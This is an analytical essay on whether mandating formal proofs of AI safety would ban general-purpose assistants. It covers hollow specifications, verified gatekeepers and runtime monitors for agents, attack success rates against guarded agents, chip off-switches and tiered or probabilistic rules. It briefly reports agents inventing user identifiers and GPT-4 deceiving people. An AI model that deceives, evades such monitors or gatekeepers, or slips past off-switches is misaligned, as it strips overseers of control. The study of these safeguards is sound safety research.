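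Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a list but returns the first number instead. It would fail a faithful specification, which would require that the result be in the list and that no other item exceed it. But an AI writing the specification might require only that the result be in the list, which is too weak to expose the mistake. Or it might read the code and require that the result equal the first item, which copies the mistake into the specification. In either case, the program would pass with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

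Wang and colleagues found both kinds of error, and more elaborate prompting didn't fully remove them. The formal specifications also predicted whether a program met its requirement less well than HoarePrompt, a method in which the model reasons about the program in ordinary language. A proof certificate might therefore give a regulator less information about a program than a careful informal review would.

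*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often specifications are empty. The researchers had models write assertions, which are statements that should hold at a given point in a program, and tested them on copies of the program with deliberate faults. Before special training, only 39.3 per cent of the assertions rejected at least one faulty copy, compared with 83.4 per cent afterwards. The models were small by current standards, so the improvement is probably a better guide to the future than the starting point. But rejecting one faulty copy is a weak test, and about one assertion in six still failed it after training.

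Other benchmarks show similar errors. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) set 400 problems in four programming languages and had AI write both the specification and the code. Checking the code only against the AI's own specification missed failures that the researchers found when they also checked whether the specification covered the requirements. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports that some errors in AI-written specifications would let incorrect code pass verification, and that AI agents write fewer correct specifications as problems get harder. Dantas and colleagues cite one system that correctly translated between 44.4 and 86.1 per cent of requirements about the order of events, depending on how it resolved ambiguities.

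These figures vary too widely to give a single error rate for AI-written specifications. All the tests also use tasks with an agreed right answer, which harmless conversation doesn't have.

### What would expose a hollow proof?

The easiest remedy is a vacuity check, in which the regulator asks for an example that meets the rule's condition. In the scoring case, the developer couldn't produce a request that scores 3. A prover can also run the check automatically by replacing the rule's conclusion with something impossible, such as "whenever the score is 3, 0 equals 1". If the prover can still prove the altered rule, the condition never occurs. The check would also catch the robot arm behind its fence, because no run of that model brings a person within 1 metre.

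But a developer could pass a vacuity check with one example, by making the scoring code return 3 for a single absurd request. The string filter passes too, because answers sometimes contain the forbidden strings. Vacuity checks catch accidents and lazy evasions, but they don't show whether a rule covers much of the danger.

A stronger remedy is to require that the specification reject deliberately bad systems, like the faulty programs in the benchmarks. A regulator could keep a collection of misbehaving assistants, including one that explains in French how to make sarin. The string filter's specification would accept that assistant, so the regulator would reject the specification. The regulator would also need some good assistants that the specification must accept, because otherwise a specification that rejects everything would pass.

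This remedy suits open-ended assistants better than the others do, because nobody has to define harm. However, it shows only that the specification rejects the assistants in the collection. The developer could add French phrases to its list and apply again, and German phrases would still get through. The regulator could keep some bad assistants secret, but it would then be testing specifications much as evaluators now test models, with the same risk of missing something that advocates of proof wanted to avoid.

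Running these tests also takes work. In the proof language Lean, earlier researchers tested a specification by turning each example into a theorem and proving it, which *AuXSpec* (2026) notes is not an easy way to get feedback. Asking a second AI whether the specification looks right would be easier, but it gives weaker evidence. *AfterVibe* (2026) points out that in the *Verus-SpecGym* research, running specifications on examples caught errors that an AI judge missed. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between large models from different companies, so two models that agree may be making the same mistake.

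The law could also require developers to publish their specifications so that outsiders can challenge them. Cohn could criticise VIPER partly because its designers had put the design in the public domain. The manufacturers kept the gate-level descriptions secret, so outsiders could not check those. She wanted every claim of verification to state how detailed the model was, which behaviours it left out and what it assumed. Publishing AI specifications would help most against narrow properties and proofs about a single component, which a machine accepts but a reader notices quickly. Anyone who saw that a "safety specification" was a list of 10,000 phrases would realise that meeting it showed little about safety. However, publishing the list would also show attackers which phrases to avoid.

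Publication would settle less for a property as open-ended as harmless conversation. Challengers would almost always win, because any specification loose enough to allow a useful assistant would probably also allow some harmful answers. The regulator would then have to decide how large a gap is too large, and a proof can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

### Why a regulator would probably accept the weak property

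Suppose the maker of a popular assistant applies for approval under a proof mandate, submitting the string filter and its valid proof. If the regulator refuses, the product disappears at once, and its users know the regulator is responsible. The company can fairly ask which specification would be good enough, and the regulator can't answer, because nobody has written one. Competitors couldn't supply one either, so a consistent regulator would have to refuse them all.

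If the regulator accepts a proof of a weak property, the file is complete and the proof passes its check. Any harm comes later, to people who may never connect it to a gap in the specification, and the official who approved the application can point to the certificate. The company would probably also have drafted the specification, since it knows the system best. Once the regulator had approved one weak property, it would struggle to demand more from the next applicant.

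The VIPER dispute shows how an official body can defend a claim that experts have rejected. In May 1991 the defence minister Kenneth Carlisle told the British Parliament that the question of proof was down to "debate among theoreticians", that the team had used the best methods available, and that VIPER remained the best design for safety-critical work (Hansard, 1991). He may have been right that VIPER was better than other chips, but that did not show that anyone had proved what the sellers claimed. A regulator could defend a proof that shows little in the same way, by saying that the assistant is at least as safe as its rivals.

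The ministry was promoting its own chip, so it had a motive that an independent regulator would lack. But it faced little pressure from users. Carlisle told Parliament that none of the ministry's safety-critical computer systems used VIPER at the time. A regulator that threatened to withdraw an assistant from millions of people would face far more opposition.

If the law lets regulators use judgement, they could refer a doubtful specification to a human expert instead of approving or refusing it outright. In Tan's trial of AI in aircraft engineering, the workflow referred part of a wing to an engineer because the calculated stresses looked acceptable but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough was missing. A regulator's approval would then rest on human judgement as well as on proof. Enforcing the rule in chips wouldn't remove the pressure either, because people would still choose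 the specification that the chips check.

Legislators could remove the regulator's discretion by writing the required property into the law. This would be easy for a property such as staying within a budget, but companies would then comply with proofs that show little about the risk of catastrophe. If legislators required a property strong enough to prevent serious harm from open-ended conversation, the law would again be a de facto ban. After a disaster involving a certified assistant, public opinion could also push a regulator to refuse every specification it had previously accepted.

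## Can a general-purpose model run inside a verified system?

Advocates of proof can answer the charge that the law is a ban by proposing to verify the software around the model instead of the model itself. This is a better reply than offering a weak specification. The usual design is a gatekeeper, a verified component that allows an action the model proposes only if the action meets the specification.

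### One action at a time

Suppose an office agent is allowed to spend up to £200 a day and tries to pay an invoice for £140. Instead of contacting the bank, the model sends the gatekeeper a structured request naming the supplier and the amount. The gatekeeper checks a ledger that the model can't edit and finds that the day's earlier payments total £90. Its world model for this purpose is one line of arithmetic, in which the total after a payment equals the total before it plus the amount. The new total would be £230, so the gatekeeper refuses the payment and returns the reason to the model. The model can then request more money from the owner or propose a part payment of £110, which the gatekeeper would release.

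A proof about the model itself would have to cover every input the model might receive. The gatekeeper only has to judge one action in one situation, after the model has chosen that action, so the size of the network makes no difference. Engineers prove once that the gatekeeper's code, which may be a few hundred lines long, never releases a payment that breaks the limit.

The proof is useful only if every payment passes through the gatekeeper and the ledger is accurate. If the agent can also use a company card saved in a web browser, the proof is still valid but no longer guarantees a limit on the agent's spending. A gatekeeper will refuse some harmless actions, since no sound rulebook can approve every safe program.

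Refusing a payment does no irreparable damage because the money stays where it is, but refusing an aircraft's next steering command can, because the aircraft keeps moving.

### A stored way out

For moving machines, engineers pair a complex, unverified controller with a simpler, verified backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as the simplex architecture. The unverified controller runs the machine until a monitor detects that a safety rule is about to be broken, and then the backup takes over. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

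Proving that a backup controller is always safe can be hard too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues removed that requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), so neither controller needs a proof. Instead, the system checks one particular escape plan at every step and stores it.

Suppose a cart is 12 metres from a wall, moving at 3 metres per second, and its speed can change by at most 1 metre per second each second. The main controller proposes speeding up to 4. The backup controller extends this into a full plan of travelling at 4, then 3, 2, 1 and stopping. The plan uses 10 metres, so the checker accepts and stores it, and the cart carries out the first second of it. Now 8 metres remain, and the main controller proposes 5. The new plan would need 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 metres, so the checker rejects it and the cart follows the stored plan,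 slowing to 3. The main controller regains control as soon as it makes a proposal that passes the check.

The safety proof is a short induction. The cart starts with a safe plan, and the checker replaces that plan only with another safe one, so the cart always has a safe plan, whatever either controller does and even if the checker runs out of time. Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft steered by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the checker in place, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and kept 1,500 feet apart.

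The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the machine moves, and on the existence of plans that stay safe forever, such as a car pulling over, a drone landing or a group of aircraft flying in circles that don't intersect. Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a checker could reject every proposal. They prove separately that the main controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe plan available, if the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and if the checker accepts every safe plan. Real systems don't fully meet these conditions, and the further they fall short, the more the user loses of what the main controller can do.

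This architecture spares engineers from analysing a complicated controller, but somebody still has to specify which outcomes are unacceptable, as somebody had to write down that the cart must not touch the wall. Ammann therefore claims too much in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by arguing that the architecture frees developers from specifying a holistic notion of safety.

### A power grid

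People can write down the unacceptable outcomes for an electricity grid. Frequency must stay within a narrow band, voltages within limits, and the current in each line below what the line can bear. Instruments measure all three.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how a gatekeeper would use them. The grid runs at 50 hertz, and the specification requires at least 49.5. When a power source fails, the spinning generators slow down, and the frequency falls at a rate of 50 × *P* / (2 × *E*) hertz per second, where *P* is the lost power in gigawatts and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines, in gigawatt-seconds. Batteries replace the lost power after one second. The largest single source is a cable that brings in 1.5 gigawatts, and *E* is 100. If the cable failed, the frequency would fall by 0.375 hertz before the batteries took over, which is within the specification.

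An AI controller now proposes to switch off several gas plants to save money, which would cut *E* to 60. The gatekeeper calculates that a cable failure would then lower the grid's frequency by 0.625 hertz, and it rejects the proposal. The gas plants keep running, so the batteries can still stabilize the grid if the cable fails. Nobody has to know why the AI made the proposal or whether a cheaper schedule would also have been safe.

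The certificate would cover one failure at a time. It would not cover a storm that cut the cable and a power station together, or batteries that took two seconds to respond. Engineers can add both cases to the model, though the grid would then have to run more cautiously, but they could not easily add every fault in every supplier's software.

It may also be possible to prove something about the AI controller itself. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann doubts that anyone can find a tidy proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable, and suggests training a second network as a certificate instead. The classic certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of the system a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number falls at every step, the system must settle. Checking such a function is again much easier than finding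 it, so AI can do the search. For machines in general, the thesis also envisages certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together.

### An office agent

The office agent reads its owner's mail, opens files, sends messages and pays bills. Its owner might want five rules.

| Rule | What the gatekeeper must know | Can it enforce the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most £200 a day | The ledger | Yes |
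| Pay only approved suppliers | The list of suppliers and their accounts | Yes |
| Write to people outside the company only after the owner confirms | The address and a record of the confirmation | Yes |
| Never send client files outside the company | Which files are confidential, and every copy made from them | Yes, with some false alarms |
| Never mislead a recipient | What is true, and what the recipient will believe | No |

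Now suppose an email that appears to come from a supplier gives new bank details. The model treats the email as genuine and tries to pay £150 into the new account. The gatekeeper blocks the payment because the account isn't on the list, however convincing the email was.

Next the agent writes to the real supplier: "We have approved your invoice and you will hear from our bank soon." The invoice is approved, but the owner has told the agent to delay payment for two months. Both halves of the sentence may be literally true, but the supplier will expect the money this week. The message passes the checks on address, confirmation and spending, so it goes out. To stop it, a gatekeeper would need a formal account of what this reader will infer. Even Ammann considers that kind of specification intractable for open-ended conversation.

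Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built and tested a gatekeeper of this type. Reviewers wrote the policy in Lean, starting from an AI's draft. It covers simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, with 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines. Rules can depend on earlier actions. For example, the agent must read an order before changing it. The gatekeeper refuses a request if data is missing or malformed. A customer's confirmation authorizes one exact action, once, and the gatekeeper records a payment before sending it, so an agent that retries after a slow response can't pay twice. Lean checks a proof that the decision code matches the logical meaning of the rules. It does this once, when engineers build the policy, so no request waits for a proof.

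Five versions of the Qwen model, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. Without the gatekeeper, the agents carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbids. With it, they carried out none, and the gatekeeper blocked 1,702 calls over two sets of runs. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7 per cent without the gatekeeper to 70.9 per cent when it explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. When it refused without an explanation, the share fell to 68.9 per cent.

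In a second test, the agents were given malicious instructions. Attacks that came directly from the user succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time without the gatekeeper and 5.9 per cent with it. But the agents in this test could only read and could not change anything, so their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 per cent to 12.5 per cent. For the telephone company, where ordinary tasks need few changes, the rate stayed at about 75 per cent. A company that sold an assistant with permissions this tight would comply with the law, but the assistant could no longer do most of what it was meant to do.

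The attacks that succeeded despite the guard support the last row of the table. When the harm was in the text of the reply, attacks succeeded in 30.2 per cent of customer-service and travel episodes with a guard, compared with 41 per cent without one. Five types of medical attack, including manipulated diagnoses and ignored allergies, still succeeded 21 to 37 per cent of the time. Sankar and colleagues say that no check on tools can catch harm in the response text.

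Their gatekeeper also blocked general shell commands, because it couldn't predict what they would do. This matters for programming agents, which run such commands constantly. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Google DeepMind, solved part of that problem by watching what a command does instead of reading it. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back any network traffic, and records which files the command read and wrote. It then commits the results or discards them.

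Every file has a label, and data keeps its label when it is copied. For example, an agent can upload a harmless status report. But if it then copies a confidential list of servers over the report and repeats the same upload command, Tether blocks the upload because the report is now confidential. If a script reads a confidential file and then writes any other file, Tether treats that file as confidential too, even if the script copied nothing secret into it, which causes some false alarms.

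Tether used one policy for all tasks on two collections of programming sessions, which held 344 attacks, some of them outside its scope. It stopped every attack within its scope, but also wrongly stopped 2.3 per cent of harmless sessions in one collection and 5 per cent in the other. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks through databases and background programs that Tether can't trace, although it can detect and block these. They also exclude purely semantic attacks, which break no rule about where data flows, and argue that no formal guardrail could prevent those without making the agent less useful. One example would be a programming assistant that quietly recommends a bad design.

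Lean checks the policy but not the code that infers what a command did, which Sistla and colleagues tested with random inputs. The guarantee also assumes that the operating system has no exploitable flaw. Tether shows that a rule about secrets can cover almost any shell command, even though shell access had seemed too open-ended to specify, provided the law allows that assumption.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) starts from a similar division for the packages of scripts and instructions that agents load. Metere treats the model as free to request anything and aims to prove only that no request outside a package's declared abilities gets through. The evidence so far is 53 software tests and a sample package.

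### How far to trust the numbers

Other evidence is less encouraging. Dantas and colleagues cite a study in which agents made up user identifiers. In that study, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Sankar and colleagues tested their gatekeeper on a successor to the same benchmark, and about 71 per cent of guarded tasks ended correctly without breaking the formal policy. Their gatekeeper takes facts such as who owns an order from the database, not from the model's output, which probably explains part of the difference. The two studies also used different models and rules.

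Dantas and colleagues graded their nine main claims with GRADE, a scale medical reviewers use to rate the certainty of evidence. Seven got the lowest grade, "very low", which means further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow fields. The other two claims got "moderate". Dantas and colleagues also found that monitors guarantee only single steps or short sequences, and that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming job can take hundreds.

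The November 2026 results came after that review but don't remove the doubt. Sankar and colleagues tested one family of fairly small models with simulated customers. They formalised only the part of each written policy that a check on tools can enforce. An AI judge that compared the sessions with the full written policy still flagged 6.5 per cent of the guarded ones, some by mistake and some for breaking rules the formal version had left out.

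The claim that a gatekeeper never releases a forbidden action is much better supported than these percentages, because it rests on a proof and on assumptions that engineers can inspect. It is less certain how much useful work gets through and how much harm the rules don't cover. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance, and formal verification of security properties ninth, among AI security priorities that still need work.

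### What became of Britain's gatekeeper programme

Safeguarded AI, the most ambitious public attempt to build gatekeepers for advanced AI, has changed course. The British government funds the £59 million programme through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA described the original aim as a gatekeeper that would give AI the kind of quantitative guarantees people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In its first thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers, which is close to the case for a law requiring proof of safety.

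In November 2025 the programme's director, David Dalrymple, cancelled an £18 million competition to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper workflow, and the money went to tools for modelling and proof instead. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary progress in AI to soon supply many of the abilities the workflow needed.

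ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, that work was meant to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than the general-purpose chat interface. The plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, but ARIA says this assumption proved false because companies did.

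Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in the new thesis that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient and puts cybersecurity first. By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals on a rolling basis from teams that would use AI to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build. The programme ends in late 2027.

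ARIA cancelled the demonstration before anyone could see the result, so none of this shows that gatekeepers fail. But legislators are unlikely to get a working example from this programme soon. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration, a verified firewall, would also protect people without restricting any model. It would make the targets harder to attack, so it would work the same whether or not the attacker's AI had a certificate.

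### Do many narrow systems add up to a general one?

To address the complaint that verified systems are narrow, Ammann proposes building many of them, so that the generality comes from the workflow that produces them.

This is plausible as a forecast about economic value. The thesis lists dozens of candidate fields, from railway signalling and medical devices to clinical trials, and AI is making the proofs easier to produce. The remaining work is finding out what each system should do. One ARIA team studying the supply of medicines had to interview more than 80 people in the industry and build a library of models of their processes before it could pick the most promising applications. That effort can be worthwhile for a supply chain that runs for decades.

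Separately verified systems may also interfere with each other. Suppose a thousand warehouses install the same certified controller, which charges their forklifts at two in the morning, when electricity is cheapest. The certified grid controller assumes that demand never rises by more than a certain amount in a minute, and the forklifts together exceed that limit. Both proofs are still valid, but the grid controller's no longer applies because its assumption is false. Ammann's programme is developing theory for combining models and proofs, which could reveal this conflict if both specifications are in the same library and somebody checks them together.

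Even if all this works, the result isn't a general-purpose system, because the certified systems cover only the jobs that somebody listed. Someone could try to cover other requests by having AI write a new world model and specification for each one. But as proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. Nobody will spend an hour auditing a specification for a question about how to word a complaint to a landlord, though an engineer may spend a month auditing one for a grid controller.

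A more realistic product would put an ordinary chat model in front of the verified systems. The user would ask for a delivery in plain English, the model would turn this into a formal request, and a verified warehouse system would carry it out safely. The assistant would be as general as before, but the proof would not cover the chat model. If the model misunderstood the user, the warehouse system would carry out the wrong delivery, though still safely.

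No such envelope covers uses where the product is text that a person reads and acts on, such as medical and legal advice, tutoring, companionship, persuasion and drafting letters. The same is true of summaries, because a summary can omit the one fact the reader needed even if every sentence in it is accurate. A gatekeeper can control who receives the text and what confidential files went into it, but not whether the text is good for the reader.

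A law that required proofs only about an AI's actions could therefore still allow agents with tools, and the proofs would prevent real harm, such as theft and leaked files. But the law would require almost nothing of a chat assistant without tools. The assistant can't make a forbidden tool call, so its developer could prove full compliance without changing anything the assistant says.

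## Would a phased, tiered or probabilistic requirement avoid a ban?

Advocates can also answer the charge that the law is a ban by changing the law instead of the system. Legislators could demand proof for simple devices before complex ones, only from the most dangerous systems, or only once the science allows it. They could also accept proof that the chance of failure is small instead of requiring certainty. These designs differ in which products a company could still sell when the law took effect.

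### Locks and off-switches first

Tegmark and Omohundro reject the objection that work on proof is premature while nobody can formally specify "Don't harm humans". They argue that proving easily specified properties would already bring large gains, especially in cybersecurity. For example, "Nobody gains access to this computer without valid credentials" is easy to write formally, although people keep finding holes in the programs meant to enforce it. Dalrymple and colleagues add the examples of DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places, expire on a set date or obey a remote off-switch.

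The off-switch would work like a prepaid meter, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro learned from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. A chip would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep computing, and each token would expire soon after the regulator issued it. To shut down a model, the regulator would stop sending tokens. The specification is "the chip does no computing without an unexpired token". The proof doesn't involve the model, so it is no harder for a large network than for a small one. If a token lasts an hour, a model could keep running for up to an hour after the regulator decides to stop it.

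A law that required only such proofs would leave every assistant on the market if the hardware could comply. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, argues that the relevant chips already have the security features needed for a first version. But those features would still need to be proved to work, and Aguirre expects robust versions to need later generations of chips. If the law covered every data-centre chip from its first day, it would shut down the data centres and the assistants that run on them. If it covered only new chips, the old ones could run for years without a proved off-switch.

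With a sensible transition, a law that started with components would avoid a ban, but it would guarantee much less. An off-switch that is proved to work helps only after somebody notices a problem and decides to use it, and a login system that is proved correct still admits anyone who has the password. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code guarding American nuclear missiles against unauthorized launch was eight zeros. A proof that nobody could launch without the code would have been valid that whole time.

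Tegmark and Omohundro treat components as the first stage of a plan whose last stage is AGI, deployed only as proof-carrying code. If a statute set a date for the last stage, it would delay the ban until that date. If the last stage needed a new vote, the statute would not contain a ban, but the regulator would already have the off-switches to enforce one.

### Proof only above a line

Dalrymple and colleagues would require developers to demonstrate safety only above a threshold. They grade models on Anthropic's scale. Level 2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving unreliable instructions for biological weapons. Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show "low-level autonomous capabilities". Dalrymple and colleagues expect guarantees based on a world model to become increasingly critical from level 3 upwards.

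In 2024 they placed many language models at level 2. The leading assistants of December 2026 belong higher because they can work alone on long jobs. Some models that anyone can download probably belong higher too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the downloadable model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked from security patches that had not yet reached users.

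Aguirre (2025), in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, instead bases his tiers on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It is strongly general if it performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at what it does best, which for a general model means a broad range of tasks.

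| Tier | Systems | What a developer needs before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one, such as GPT-4 (general) or the protein predictor AlphaFold (intelligent) | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | A safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus requirements that include a non-removable off-switch, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use |
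| 4 | Any model above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Nothing suffices until an international agreement raises the cap |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence of any kind, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. National authorities would have to approve it.

The leading assistants of 2026 are general, work at expert level in many fields and can act alone, so they would fall in tier 3. A company could not easily avoid tier 3 by removing an assistant's tools, because the definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could easily turn into agents. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that a loop of a few lines of code is enough to do this. No developer can currently guarantee that a model is robust to malicious use, so the leading assistants would go off sale. Aguirre would probably not regard this as a defect, since he hopes companies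 will not develop full AGI until they can make it trustworthy, safe and controllable.

It is less clear whether they reach tier 4. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic says most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, a tenth of Aguirre's cap. A commenter replied that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Aguirre's counting method would also raise some totals, because it includes the computing used for any larger model that produced training data for the one on sale.

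A fixed line also covers more models every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the first model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Better algorithms, however, let developers build dangerous models below the line. Aguirre accepts that regulators may have to lower the cap over time, or replace it with rules about capability if computing stops being a useful measure.

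Tiers avoid a ban on general-purpose AI as a class. Under Aguirre's scheme, the maker of GPT-4, a general-purpose system, would need at most a safety case. A person who uses an assistant to tidy up letters might hardly notice the law. But the law would still ban the most capable assistants, which people now use for programming and research. Downloaded copies of banned models would keep running unless chips enforced the rule.

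Aguirre also proposes strict liability for systems strong in all three properties, meaning a company would pay for the harm its product causes even if it was not careless. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, trained with little computing, or guaranteed safe. Companies could keep selling every existing assistant when the law took effect, and proof of safety would be an optional way to reduce their legal risk. The cost of liability could still amount to a ban if no insurer would cover a general-purpose agent.

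### "Until we can"

In December 2023, Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, asked a Canadian parliamentary committee to ban the development of models above some level of capability, and therefore of computing power. The ban would apply "unless and until developers can prove" that a model won't have certain dangerous capabilities (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2023). Harris argued that nobody could predict what a larger model would be able to do. He said OpenAI's own researchers had no idea that GPT-4 would be able to deceive people or find security holes by itself.

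He later told the committee, "We're not talking about a blanket ban," according to openparliament.ca. The word "until" was meant to give companies a reason to develop a scientific theory that predicts when dangerous capabilities emerge. The committee was studying Bill C-27, which contained a proposed AI law and died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

Harris's rule would have left existing models alone but immediately stopped all development above the line, because no developer had such a theory. Developers still lack one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as something developers discover after training. The rule would therefore have been a de facto ban above the line until researchers developed such a theory.

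His defence is partly fair, because a ban that ends when a condition is met differs from a permanent one. Companies with billions at stake would have a strong reason to meet the condition, and they could do much of the research on models below the threshold, by trying to predict what a slightly larger model that is still permitted will do and then training it to check.

But a good theory might not lift the ban. It might correctly predict that the next model will be able to write malware, since models that are good at programming usually can. Harris's condition concerns what a model is able to do, so filters and monitoring would not satisfy it. The broad abilities of general-purpose models include dangerous ones, so the theory could show that the law forbids these models.

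Computing power has also tracked capability less closely than Harris expected. He told the committee that developers would scale up frontier systems by hundreds to thousands of times by 2026. If Parliament had required proof of safety only above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which an American executive order of the time required developers to report, Anthropic could have legally developed most of its 2026 models without any proof.

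### A bound instead of certainty

Because chat models pick words partly at random, a law could reasonably require a low probability of failure rather than no failures. Dalrymple and colleagues count a proven upper limit on that probability as a full guarantee. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only the top three levels strong. At level 8, a test program can calculate how much of the space of possible situations it has not yet covered. At level 9, the verifier proves that the true probability of failure is no higher than a stated number. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Tegmark and Omohundro also list proving bounds on probability among their research challenges.

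Suppose an agent breaks its specification with probability ε on each action, independently of its other actions. As with errors in the robot arm's world model, the chance that it takes *n* actions without a violation is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−εn) when ε is small. If ε is one in a million and the agent takes a million actions, the chance is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance over the same million actions, ε has to be about one in a hundred million.

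A regulator could try to establish by testing alone that the failure rate is below ε. If the true failure rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing no failure in *N* independent trials would be about e^(−N/1,000,000), which falls to 5 per cent when *N* is about 3 million. A developer would therefore need about that many trials without a failure to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one in a million. If one trial failed, the developer would need about 4.7 million in total.

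| Chance of a violation per action | Chance of a million actions without a violation | Failure-free trials needed to show it by testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 300 million |

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is generous, because a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing this test.

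Developers can run 300 million automated trials, at least for short tasks. Making those trials resemble real use is harder. Dalrymple and colleagues note that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and the earlier mileage would then be weak evidence of the new risk. Similarly, some users of an assistant search for wording that gets past its safeguards, and a failure rate measured on ordinary questions doesn't bound the chance that they succeed.

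One way to reach a very low failure rate is to combine safeguards. If two filters each miss one harmful request in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, one in a million gets past both. But if the second filter misses a tenth of the requests that got past the first, one in 10,000 gets past both. Filters trained on similar data are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

Legislators could also limit how long a guarantee has to last. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. With ε at one in a million, a system licensed for 10,000 actions has a 99 per cent chance of completing them without a violation. Over a hundred such licences in a row, or a million actions, that chance falls to 37 per cent. Short licences help only if the regulator learns something between them,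 such as that users have found a new attack.

The acceptable rate also depends on how many agents are running. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. If each took 100 actions a day, one violation in a hundred million actions would mean 2,000 violations every day. That would be an excellent record if the violations were late refunds, but a disaster if they were usable instructions for a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want society to set a risk curve stating how often per year it will tolerate harm of each size.

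A probabilistic requirement would make compliance possible for an agent behind a gatekeeper, or for any system with a precise rule and a good model of its surroundings. It would help conversational assistants much less, because proving a bound on the probability of harmful advice still requires a definition of harmful advice and a model of the people who receive it. If the law insisted on a proven bound, companies would have to withdraw open-ended assistants as soon as it took effect, just as they would under a demand for certainty. Accepting estimates from testing would let many assistants stay, but the law would then no longer require proof.

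### Accepting weaker evidence

Some proposals keep the burden on the developer but drop the requirement of proof. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), describes four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For very powerful systems, the developer could rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned credibility.

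In an inability argument, a developer might claim that its assistant can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. To support the claim, it gives some amateurs the assistant and others only a search engine, sets both groups a harmless task of similar difficulty, and finds that both fail equally often. A regulator could accept this without a formal specification. Inability arguments are easiest to make for weak models and stop working as models improve, so developers of the most capable assistants would need one of the other three types of argument.

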